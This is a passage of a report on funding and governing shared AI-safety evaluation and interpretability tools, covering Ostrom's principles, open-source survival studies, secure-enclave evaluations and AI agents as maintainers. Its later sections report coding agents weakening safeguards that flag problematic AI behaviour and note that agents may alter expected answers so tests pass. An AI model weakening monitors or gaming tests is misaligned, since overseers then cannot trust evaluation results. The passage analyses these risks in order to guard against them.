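Philanthropic money may also partly depend on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of giving from Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings. The budget of a host that refuses money from all AI companies could still rise and fall with their share prices.

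The size of a host's reserves matters as much as who its donors are. For example, a nonprofit might employ five engineers at $120,000 each, or $600,000 a year, and get 60% of this from one company. If the company withdraws, the nonprofit loses $360,000 a year. With a year's spending in reserve, it can keep everyone for 20 months while it looks for other donors. With only two months' spending, $100,000, it has less than four months, and its managers will find it hard to publish a result that the company dislikes.

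ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that provides free tools for online safety, began with more public information about its backers. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, or nearly $7 million a year. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and the chat service Discord were among its founding partners. Discord has also contributed Osprey, the system it built to investigate abuse on its own platform.

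ROOST can take the industry's money with less risk to its credibility than an evaluation host such as Meridian can. A company that uses a moderation tool on its own platform generally wants the tool to catch abuse, but a company whose model is tested with Petri also has a reason to want a good score. Meridian therefore has more to gain than ROOST from naming its donors publicly and limiting the share of its budget that any one AI company can provide.

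## Rules for governing shared software

A host can hold a tool's money and own its name without settling who may change the code, who must review changes, or who decides when people disagree. The best-known research on rules like these is about fisheries, forests and irrigation canals.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Many scholars and officials concluded that a shared resource needs either a private owner or government control.

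The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had managed without either. The users of a resource often made and enforced their own rules. In one comparison by Ostrom's colleagues, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. In another, 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had informal rules about who could fish where, and the other 11 had no organisation.

Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but successful communities used too many different ones. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. She therefore looked for broader features that lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out eight of these "design principles". In their later, slightly revised form, they are:

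1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more bear more of the costs.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow if somebody keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
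7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, groups at several levels share the work of governing it.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. Describing an earlier version of the review, Ostrom reported that in about two-thirds of the studies, lasting arrangements followed most of the principles and failed ones did not.

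### Maintainers' attention as the shared resource

Most of these principles help stop people from taking too much of a shared resource, which can't happen with a software library because copying code doesn't use it up.

Eghbal's 2020 book *Working in Public* offers a way around this difficulty. In passages quoted in *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), Eghbal argues that finished code is a public good, but producing it works like a commons because it uses up maintainers' attention. A contribution is "extractive" if evaluating it takes maintainers more effort than the contribution is worth.

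Reviewers' attention can run out. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes a team of six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day. At an hour each, that would be five hours of reviewing per person per day. The paper also cites the Linux kernel's security mailing list, where different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

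Eghbal also argued that maintainers can't stop users from competing for their attention, but this is less true than it was in 2020. According to Baltes and colleagues, in June 2026 GitHub began limiting the number of open pull requests from people without permission to change the code. GitHub said in *welcome to the eternal september of open source* that it was also considering requiring people to link a pull request to an issue before opening it.

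Newcomers use up reviewing time, but unlike cows on a pasture, they can also add to the resource they use. Suppose a newcomer's first pull request takes three hours to review, and one newcomer in 50 stays and later does 200 hours of reviewing. The average newcomer then contributes 200/50 = 4 hours, more than the three spent on their first pull request. If so much generated code arrives that only one newcomer in 500 stays, the average falls to 0.4 hours, and accepting code from everyone exhausts the team.

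The comparison is weakest where users have no lasting stake in the project. Fishers who take too much this year catch less next year, but someone who sends a careless pull request may never come back to deal with the consequences. In *Learning from Open Source Communities* (2022), Eghbal said that Ostrom's work mostly applies to "clubs", projects where many of the users also contribute, and less well to "stadiums", where one or two developers serve a large audience. TransformerLens looks like a stadium, since it has one primary maintainer and hundreds of repositories rely on it.

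*Common Pool Pushovers* (2020) raises a related objection, that an open-source licence lets anybody in and so doesn't set the kind of boundary Ostrom described. It also repeats Ostrom's own warning against making policy from metaphors. Some governments nationalised forests that villages had managed under their own rules, which in effect opened them to everyone, with disastrous results. But a licence governs only copying, so a project can let everyone use its code and still limit who may ask for a review.

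### What predicted success on SourceForge

The largest test of Ostrom's ideas in software used data from SourceForge, then the main website for hosting open-source projects. Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, classified all 174,333 projects in a 2009 copy of the site's records. They counted a project as successful in its first stage if it published a release. To succeed in the second stage, it needed three meaningful releases and at least a few users who found it useful, so a small team with a small audience could qualify.

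| State of the project in 2009 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 67,126 | 39% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 53,450 | 31% |
| Successful after a first release | 24,899 | 14% |
| Active, but too early to judge | 28,858 | 17% |

Other accounts give different percentages because they leave out the last row. MediaShift (2013) reports that 17% of projects were successful and 46% were abandoned before a first release. Without that row, 83% of projects count as abandoned, which is probably the source of the common claim that more than 80% of open-source projects fail. That figure is a poor guide to the prospects of an established library because it includes projects that never released anything, some of which were student assignments that nobody meant to continue. Among projects that had published a release and could be judged, 32% succeeded.

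Schweik and English invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to take a survey about leadership and rules, and got 1,403 usable answers, a response rate of less than 3%. Successful projects tended to have leaders who worked hard and set clear goals before the first release. A statistical model correctly classified 71% of these projects as successful or abandoned.

For projects past their first release, the model's predictions were right 90% of the time. The best predictors were downloads and reports in the bug tracker, followed by leadership and help from people outside the team. Successful projects were also more likely to have funding and to offer small tasks for volunteers. Schweik and English conclude that a large user community helps to cause success. However, they defined success partly by measures of use and popularity, so downloads could be expected to predict it.

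The survey did not support Ostrom's third principle, that the people affected by rules should help to make them. One leader made the major decisions in most projects, whether successful or abandoned. The survey gave slightly more support to the second principle, that rules should fit local conditions, because larger successful projects had somewhat more formal rules than smaller ones. Most of the teams had only one to three developers, though, so the survey is a poor test of rules for large groups.

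### Rules and survival at Apache

Apache's projects discuss their rules on public mailing lists, so their rules are easier to study. In *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022), Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues examined 253 projects that had left Apache's Incubator, 204 by graduating and 49 by retiring. They trained a language model to find sentences that stated a rule or norm, such as how long a vote stays open, and ran it on 1.2 million emails. It flagged about 313,000 sentences, but in a test about a third of the sentences it flagged were not rules.

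For each month, they also mapped who had replied to whom and who had changed which files. They then asked whether talk about rules came before changes in these networks, using a method called Granger causality. If X is the number of rule statements in a month and Y is the number of files changed, the test fits

Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂

and checks whether the two X terms improve the prediction. If they do, X "Granger-causes" Y, which means only that it helps to forecast Y. Some third event, such as an approaching release, could be behind both.

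Graduated projects had more rule statements than retired ones, but they also sent more email overall. Of the 72 Granger tests, 31 found a link, 15 in graduated projects and 16 in retired ones. Rules and collaboration therefore seem to change together whether or not a project succeeds. The tests don't show whether more talk about rules was followed by more or less work.

The group forecasts project survival with a model that uses only the collaboration networks, as Ramchandran, Yin and Filkov (2022) explain in *Exploring Apache Incubator Project Trajectories with APEX*. The group's 2022 study of rules is separate and does not use rules to predict survival, although people sometimes describe the research that way.

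*Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, gives more direct but less encouraging evidence. It measured how closely the emails of 208 projects reflected Apache's written policies. Projects followed the policies most closely on topics where Apache had written the most rules, but following them closely had little association with whether a project graduated. This is surprising because Apache graduates projects partly for meeting its requirements, such as releasing code under its licence. But all 208 projects worked under the same policies, so the study can't show how they would have done without any.

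### Who may submit and who reviews

Maintainers of a shared collection of evaluations have to decide which rules to write down first. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) compared 109 documents from three deep-learning frameworks and found workflow rules, such as how to propose a change, in all three. Rules about hierarchy varied a lot among the frameworks.

Under the first principle, the collection would let anyone use the evaluations and report a fault with a log, but accept code only from approved contributors, much as Inspect Evals does now. It would also list the evaluations that the maintainers promise to repair. Some projects set boundaries like these, but there is little evidence of how the boundaries affect their survival. Such boundaries could make it harder to recruit new maintainers, so the collection needs to publish how contributors can become approved. For example, a newcomer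 could reproduce two reported faults and then fix a small one under supervision.

Baltes and colleagues would also make every contributor name the AI tools they used, list what they checked by hand and explain how they tested the change. The same questions would apply to code that people say they wrote themselves, because nobody can verify that claim. These questions could now usefully put off people who haven't tested their code. Eric Raymond's 2001 warning that projects lose contributors with every extra requirement was a stronger argument when most submissions took real work. An AI tool can answer the questions too, so if an answer looks doubtful, a reviewer could ask the contributor to explain the changed lines in person.

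The second principle suggests stricter checks for riskier changes. A corrected spelling mistake needs only a glance, but a new scoring rule could change published results, so it needs a rerun and a second reviewer. The SourceForge survey supports this idea a little.

Under the same principle, people who benefit more should also contribute more. Suppose the collection gets 30 submissions a month from approved contributors and each takes four hours to review, for a total of 120 hours. If contributors do the first three hours of review on each other's submissions, the maintainers are left with 30 hours. The rule comes from irrigation, where farmers who get more water may owe more days of canal repair, and applying it to software is mostly an analogy. Sharing reviews this way would fail if the first reviews were so careless that maintainers had to repeat them.

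Monitoring, the fourth principle, is easier in software than at sea because the repository records every change. Baltes and colleagues suggest running the test for a bug fix on the old code, where it should fail. Similarly, a contributor who fixes a scoring rule could supply a saved answer that the old rule scored incorrectly. Maintainers should also track their review hours, since those are the resource that can run out. Automated tests are ordinary practice, but the idea that monitors should answer to users is borrowed by analogy.

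### Penalties, disputes and users' say

Ostrom's fifth principle calls for penalties that start small. The collection could return an incomplete submission, then limit a repeat offender to one open pull request, and finally withdraw approval. Experience with this approach in software is discouraging. *respectful open source* (2026) describes curl, the terminal program Ghostty and the drawing tool tldraw as projects whose maintainers tried milder measures before drastic ones. Ghostty permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code, and tldraw stopped accepting outside pull requests.

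These cases are consistent with the principle, because a small penalty works only on people who expect to come back. Approved contributors could lose their approval, but a stranger can just open a new account. The collection should therefore use graduated penalties for approved contributors and rely on its boundary for everyone else.

Disputes are likely even among people who behave well. The author of a benchmark might complain that the collection's version marks correct answers as wrong, while the maintainer who wrote that version disagrees. Both could run their versions on the same 50 saved answers and publish the differences. If they still disagreed, a maintainer who had not worked on that evaluation would decide within two weeks and give reasons. Because the collection has only three maintainers, it should name an outsider in advance to decide disputes that involve all of them. The evidence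 from software for this sixth principle is mostly anecdotal. The RubyGems dispute went badly when nobody had agreed who would decide, but one case can't show that a procedure would have prevented that.

Users could have a say without running the project. The maintainers could publish each proposed rule two weeks before it takes effect, answer the main objections, and ask the user groups once a year which evaluations to keep repairing. Each group should have one vote, so that a large laboratory can't outvote everyone else by registering all its staff. Given the SourceForge results, the reasons for doing this are fairness and users' knowledge of faults, rather than evidence that voting keeps projects alive.

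The seventh and eighth principles concern outside bodies. In software, the role of government usually falls to the host, the main funder or GitHub, any of which can overrule the maintainers. A hosting agreement should therefore give the maintainers control of the technical rules, whatever legal form the host takes. The collection could also let specialists in fields such as cybersecurity manage their own evaluations, while the three maintainers handle the code that all evaluations share. Apache and many other large projects divide authority in this way, but evidence that it helps small collections is lacking, and three maintainers can't staff many committees.

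### Projects with one leader

Small projects may not need Ostrom's principles if one leader makes the major decisions in most successful projects. Linux and the text editor Vim became famous under their founders. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites research on online game communities which found that the most successful ones gave their administrators even more power. A single leader can also make decisions much faster than a committee. Much the same applies to a company that pays for most of the work.

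But most abandoned SourceForge projects also had a single leader, so a single leader can't explain why others succeeded. A leader can also follow most of the principles without holding a vote, for example by stating who may submit code, checking risky changes more carefully and letting someone else hear appeals. Users also have some power because they can fork the code if the leader ignores them.

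A project run by one person is most fragile when that person leaves or dies. After decades under one leader, Python's developers switched to an elected board, and Open Data Kit, a set of tools for collecting data, changed its governance in 2017 because a founder died. Noori and colleagues studied the governance files of 637 GitHub projects and found that the latest versions defined more roles and responsibilities than the first. The study included only projects with such a file, so it can't show that sharing power made them last longer.

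For TransformerLens, an elected board would probably take up more of the maintainer's time than it saved. A page naming a successor and listing who can publish releases would be more useful. The case for consulting users is stronger for an evaluation collection, because changing one scoring rule can make results from dozens of groups incomparable.

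## Where alignment research differs from ordinary open source

Most research on open-source maintenance concerns widely used software whose developers lose nothing by making it public. Some alignment tools have far fewer users. An evaluation collection, for example, has only dozens of main user groups, so its maintainers can consult them. Making an alignment tool public can also have drawbacks for its developers.

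### A few large funders

Ordinary open-source libraries are short of money partly because no single user gains enough to pay for the upkeep. In alignment research, one donor may fund many of the users. For example, if an evaluation harness costs $120,000 a year to maintain and saves each of ten research groups $40,000 a year, a fund that supports four of those groups saves $160,000 of its own grant money by paying for the maintainer. It comes out ahead even if nobody else contributes.

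The 2025 rescue of Inspect Evals fits this argument, since a few regrantors filled its budget gap without collecting anything from users. But one funder's decision had caused the gap.

A second large funder reduces this risk but may wait for the first to pay. If two funders each value the harness at $400,000, the formula for the volunteer's dilemma gives a (120/400)² = 9% chance that neither acts. In practice, two foundations can talk to each other about who will pay, which thousands of users can't do.

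Funders may also stop giving at the same time. Suppose five donors each have a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop that year is about 1 in 100,000. If their money all comes from shares in the same AI company, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. A maintainer therefore gains less from a fifth donor of the same kind than from one whose income doesn't depend on AI.

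### When a tool should lapse

A file compression program can do the same job for decades, but a tool for studying AI models may be built around models that nobody studies three years later. It can then be right to stop maintaining the tool. Some of the robustness tools that became inactive within a few years may have been dropped for this reason, though their commit records can't show whether they were.

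The evaluation group METR built a platform called Vivaria in 2023 and later replaced it carefully with Inspect. On Vivaria's home page, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and tells existing users that it is winding down new features. Vivaria still works, and its code remains public.

METR also measured how the move affected its estimates of each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks.

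| Model | Time horizon on Vivaria | Time horizon on Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's prompts and tools suited those two models slightly better. When METR ran three models on an updated set of tasks, the differences nearly disappeared.

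Even with this replacement, METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Nobody can now check how much the old platform affected the withdrawn models' scores.

To tell a healthy replacement from a loss, a funder can ask former users what they use now. If eight out of ten name the same successor, and somebody has run both tools on the same models, the replacement is probably healthy. The other two are also worth calling, since the successor may lack something they need. If all ten have instead gone back to writing private scripts, the field has lost a shared tool.

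Switching also takes time and money. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research expected that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks and that new features would arrive more slowly from a framework it didn't own. If ten groups each spend three weeks of a $120,000-a-year engineer's time, the move costs about $69,000 in total. That is less than one year of upkeep for the old harness, so switching saves money within a year if someone already maintains the new one.

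### Private tests and restricted access

Open-source developers normally publish everything, but publishing a test's questions can leak the questions into training data. Authors should therefore decide before publishing whether they would mind an AI company training on the test. If they would, they have to restrict access, and Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to do this. Each owner of a private test has different rules, which makes it hard for the maintainers of Inspect Evals to get results on such tests.

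The simplest scheme is to keep some questions back. Suppose a benchmark's owner randomly divides 1,000 questions into a public half and a private half, and a model scores 74% on the public half and 66% on the private one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 500 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 500) = 0.029,

so the 95% margin is about 5.7 points. A gap of eight points is good evidence that the model has learned from the public questions.

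But the private half doesn't stay private for long if evaluators send it to a company's servers. Most outside evaluators have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they send questions to the model and see only its answers. The company receives every question and could save it. Giving evaluators the model's weights would avoid this, but the company would then risk losing control of weights that were very expensive to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this as a conflict between two legitimate needs for secrecy.

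A secure enclave is one way to meet both needs. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. In a typical arrangement, the company and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. After checking the fingerprint, each side sends the enclave the key to its own encrypted material. The program runs the model on the questions inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

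*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google and four other organisations tried this on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. According to Google DeepMind (2026), both sides could verify cryptographically that their material stayed private. An earlier pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open model as a stand-in. The American evaluation centre CAISI has since agreed to work with OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both pilots, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

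The newer pilot shows that the method works with a company's real weights, but it used Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The test also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chip's encryption to keep their questions from Google. Tests of agents that use the internet would be harder to protect, because each outgoing request could reveal part of the task.

Some tools also need restrictions to prevent misuse. A program that finds ways around a model's safeguards can help an attacker as well as a developer, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that people could use evaluation tools to make models more dangerous. UK AISI publishes its methods and infrastructure only "where we can". In most cases, maintainers can publish the harness and restrict only the dangerous data or attack methods.

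Secrecy makes maintenance harder, since outsiders can't correct wrong answers they aren't allowed to see. The owner of a private test could have it checked by what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean team, people who see confidential material but have no part in competitive decisions. The owner could also replace a fifth of the questions each year and publish the old ones. Researchers would then find some of the errors, though only after the questions had been retired.

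### Results that rivals and regulators must trust

Rivals and regulators have to trust a test's results, so it matters who controls the test. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs for this reason. The same concern applies to Inspect Evals because, according to its Manifund application, people use its evaluations in high-stakes work, including testing models before release.

Who controls a test matters less when the code is open and the test is public with a fixed answer key, because a company that suspects unfair treatment can rerun the test and publish what it finds. This safeguard is much weaker for a private test. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the questions were fair or that the answer key was right. Users therefore have to put more trust in whoever wrote the test when it is better protected against leaks.

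Rival companies could each nominate a member of the clean team that checks a private test. All the members would see the same questions, and any member could object to a question before the results came out. Members would have to keep the questions from their colleagues, which a company can promise but outsiders can't easily verify. Independent experts chosen jointly by the companies would be safer, if enough of them exist.

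The field's small size makes independence difficult. One engineer listed in the 2025 application planned to work on Inspect Evals while also doing contract work for Anthropic. This isn't evidence of bias, and a rule against such overlaps could leave a project without qualified people. A maintainer could instead disclose the other job and have colleagues approve scoring changes that affect that company's models.

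### AI companies as users

AI companies could easily pay for the tools they use, so a lack of money isn't the obstacle. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At that rate, 50 days of one researcher's use equals an engineer's salary of $120,000, though OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower.

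Companies may prefer to put their resources into private tools. An internal tool can work with unreleased models and the company's own computers, and the company can change it without outside agreement. Anthropic's Garcon was one such tool. Very little public evidence shows how much better companies' current tools are than shared ones, so claims of a large gap are mostly guesswork.

An organisation might still choose a shared tool to avoid building features itself. According to UK AISI, Apollo gave up control and quick changes in return for features that it would have needed months to build. Large AI companies have less to gain from this trade because they can afford to build such features themselves.

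AI companies have a stronger reason to make sure their models work in a harness that governments use, such as Inspect. Until a fix in October, Claude models that Inspect did not recognise could fail with an error when an agent's tools changed, according to Inspect's *Changelog* (2026). If an evaluator mistakes a crash like that for a failed task, the model looks less capable than it is. A company could sign a service contract with Inspect's maintainers to test each new model before release, but the contract would not cover work that helps everyone equally, such as correcting an old answer key.

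### AI agents as maintainers

If AI agents can do most of the upkeep, maintainers may need much less funding. The best recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code that runs models and serves their answers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

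Repairing an evaluation often takes a few hours, so the 46% figure is a reasonable starting point. Suppose a repair takes a person h hours, reviewing an agent's attempt takes r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a person has to redo every failed repair, the expected human time is

r + (1 − p) × h.

Suppose a task takes a maintainer 3 hours by hand (h) and reviewing an agent's attempt takes 1 hour (r). An agent that succeeds 46% of the time reduces the expected work to 2.62 hours, a saving of 13%. At a 79% success rate, the work takes 1.63 hours, a saving of nearly half. At 25%, it takes 3.25 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. The agent saves time only if its success rate (p) is greater than r/h, so faster review helps as much as a better agent.

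The success rates of OpenAI's agents may not carry over to open-source projects. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise since March could come from choosing more suitable tasks. Researchers also know their own code well, which makes it easier to describe a task and spot a bad answer. In interviews, they complained about "AI slop" and agents' weak research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the success rate doubled in seven months, so a calculation based on a 46% success rate may soon be too pessimistic.

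The 2026 academic work is less informative about what agents can do now. *Artificial Intelligence in Open Source Software Engineering* (Karim, Lu and Goggins, 2026) reviews research from the previous five years on uses such as sorting bug reports and helping newcomers. It concludes that AI should assist maintainers rather than replace them, but much of that research predates today's agents. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) argues that once agents write the code, the scarce resource is coordination, meaning deciding which problems matter and which changes to accept. The paper doesn't measure this, though curl's flood of AI-written reports and code is consistent with it.

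TransformerLens is well suited to agents because a program can check much of their work. Larson, who is building the tool that drafts adapters with Claude, hopes to eventually automate the whole job. The library's test suite would check each adapter's outputs, but it could miss a hook attached to the wrong intermediate value. The model's final output may then be correct while every experiment that uses the hook is wrong. Someone who understands the architecture should therefore reproduce a known interpretability result before the project lists the model as supported.

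Inspect Evals already gives agents a large share of its routine work. Under the instructions in the project's *AGENTS.md*, an agent given a link to a failed automated test finds the cause, fixes it, reruns the test and opens a pull request. When it brings an evaluation up to the project's standards, it records how well it understands each requirement and leaves alone any it doesn't understand. Agents also search transcripts for signs that a model failed because of a missing dependency or succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

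People still have to approve every change to the collection's code. The automatic review checks the code without running the evaluation, so it can't show whether the evaluation works. According to Inspect Evals, a review by Claude can block a new entry in the register of outside evaluations, but a maintainer can override the review and the author can appeal.

Changes to scoring need the most care because the quickest way to make a failing test pass is sometimes to change the answer it expects. Agents working on Inspect Evals must check the versioning rules if a repair affects datasets, expected values or scores, but following those rules doesn't make the new answer correct. If agents attempt 100 repairs and fail at 54, and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, about five bad repairs will reach users.

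Agents that maintain safety tests may be changing the tests that people use to judge them or their successors. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent may do this without a hidden motive, because removing a check can be the easiest way to finish a task. Having another company's model review the change would help, but the two models may miss the same problems. A named person should approve any change to scoring or monitoring and be able to explain it without asking the agent.

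That person also has to decide which evaluations to keep and who may publish releases, and respond to users when a published score turns out to be wrong. Agents can gather evidence for these decisions, but users need someone who will still be responsible for the outcome next year. Agents will therefore probably make each repair cheaper but reduce the cost of keeping at least one expert available much less.

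### Errors spread by a shared standard

An incorrect fix does more damage in a shared tool than in a private one. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure, and that if everyone in a field runs the same tests, they may all overlook abilities that those tests don't measure.

Suppose ten groups each write their own version of a test, and each version has a 10% chance of a serious error. On average one group will be wrong, and the other nine will probably notice that its results look odd. If the groups instead share one version and check it together, the chance of an error might fall to 2%, which would lower the average number of groups with wrong results from one to 0.2. But when the shared version is wrong, all ten groups get the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes it look reliable.

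Widely used tools contain such errors. Before the same October release, Inspect could end a whole test sample when an agent running in an isolated environment reached its own limit, instead of stopping only that agent. Errors can also spread when tests are copied. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on the one in Inspect Evals, so an error there could have entered the work of two governments.

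The analysis can be wrong even when the test runs properly. In 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Estimates for older models changed less, so the mistake had also made progress look faster. Forecasts that used the earlier estimates inherited the error. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices because its tasks are becoming too easy for the newest models.

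Research groups may come to rely more on shared tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a good test takes more money and expertise to build, fewer groups will build their own.

To catch these errors, a funder could pay a second team to reimplement only the few evaluations that influence decisions about releasing a model. The second team would work from the published description, without looking at the first team's code. Both teams would then run the same models and investigate any difference larger than chance would explain. METR compared Vivaria and Inspect in much the same way and detected an effect too small to see in the headline estimates.

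Abbas and colleagues also propose a shared database of trusted results, so that organisations stop paying to run the same evaluation repeatedly. This would save money, but some of those repeated runs serve as checks. Rerunning a random 5% of the database's entries each year could keep that benefit. The database should also record the software version behind every score. Then, when maintainers find a fault like the one in Inspect's agent limits, they could look up which results it may have affected and warn the people who published them.
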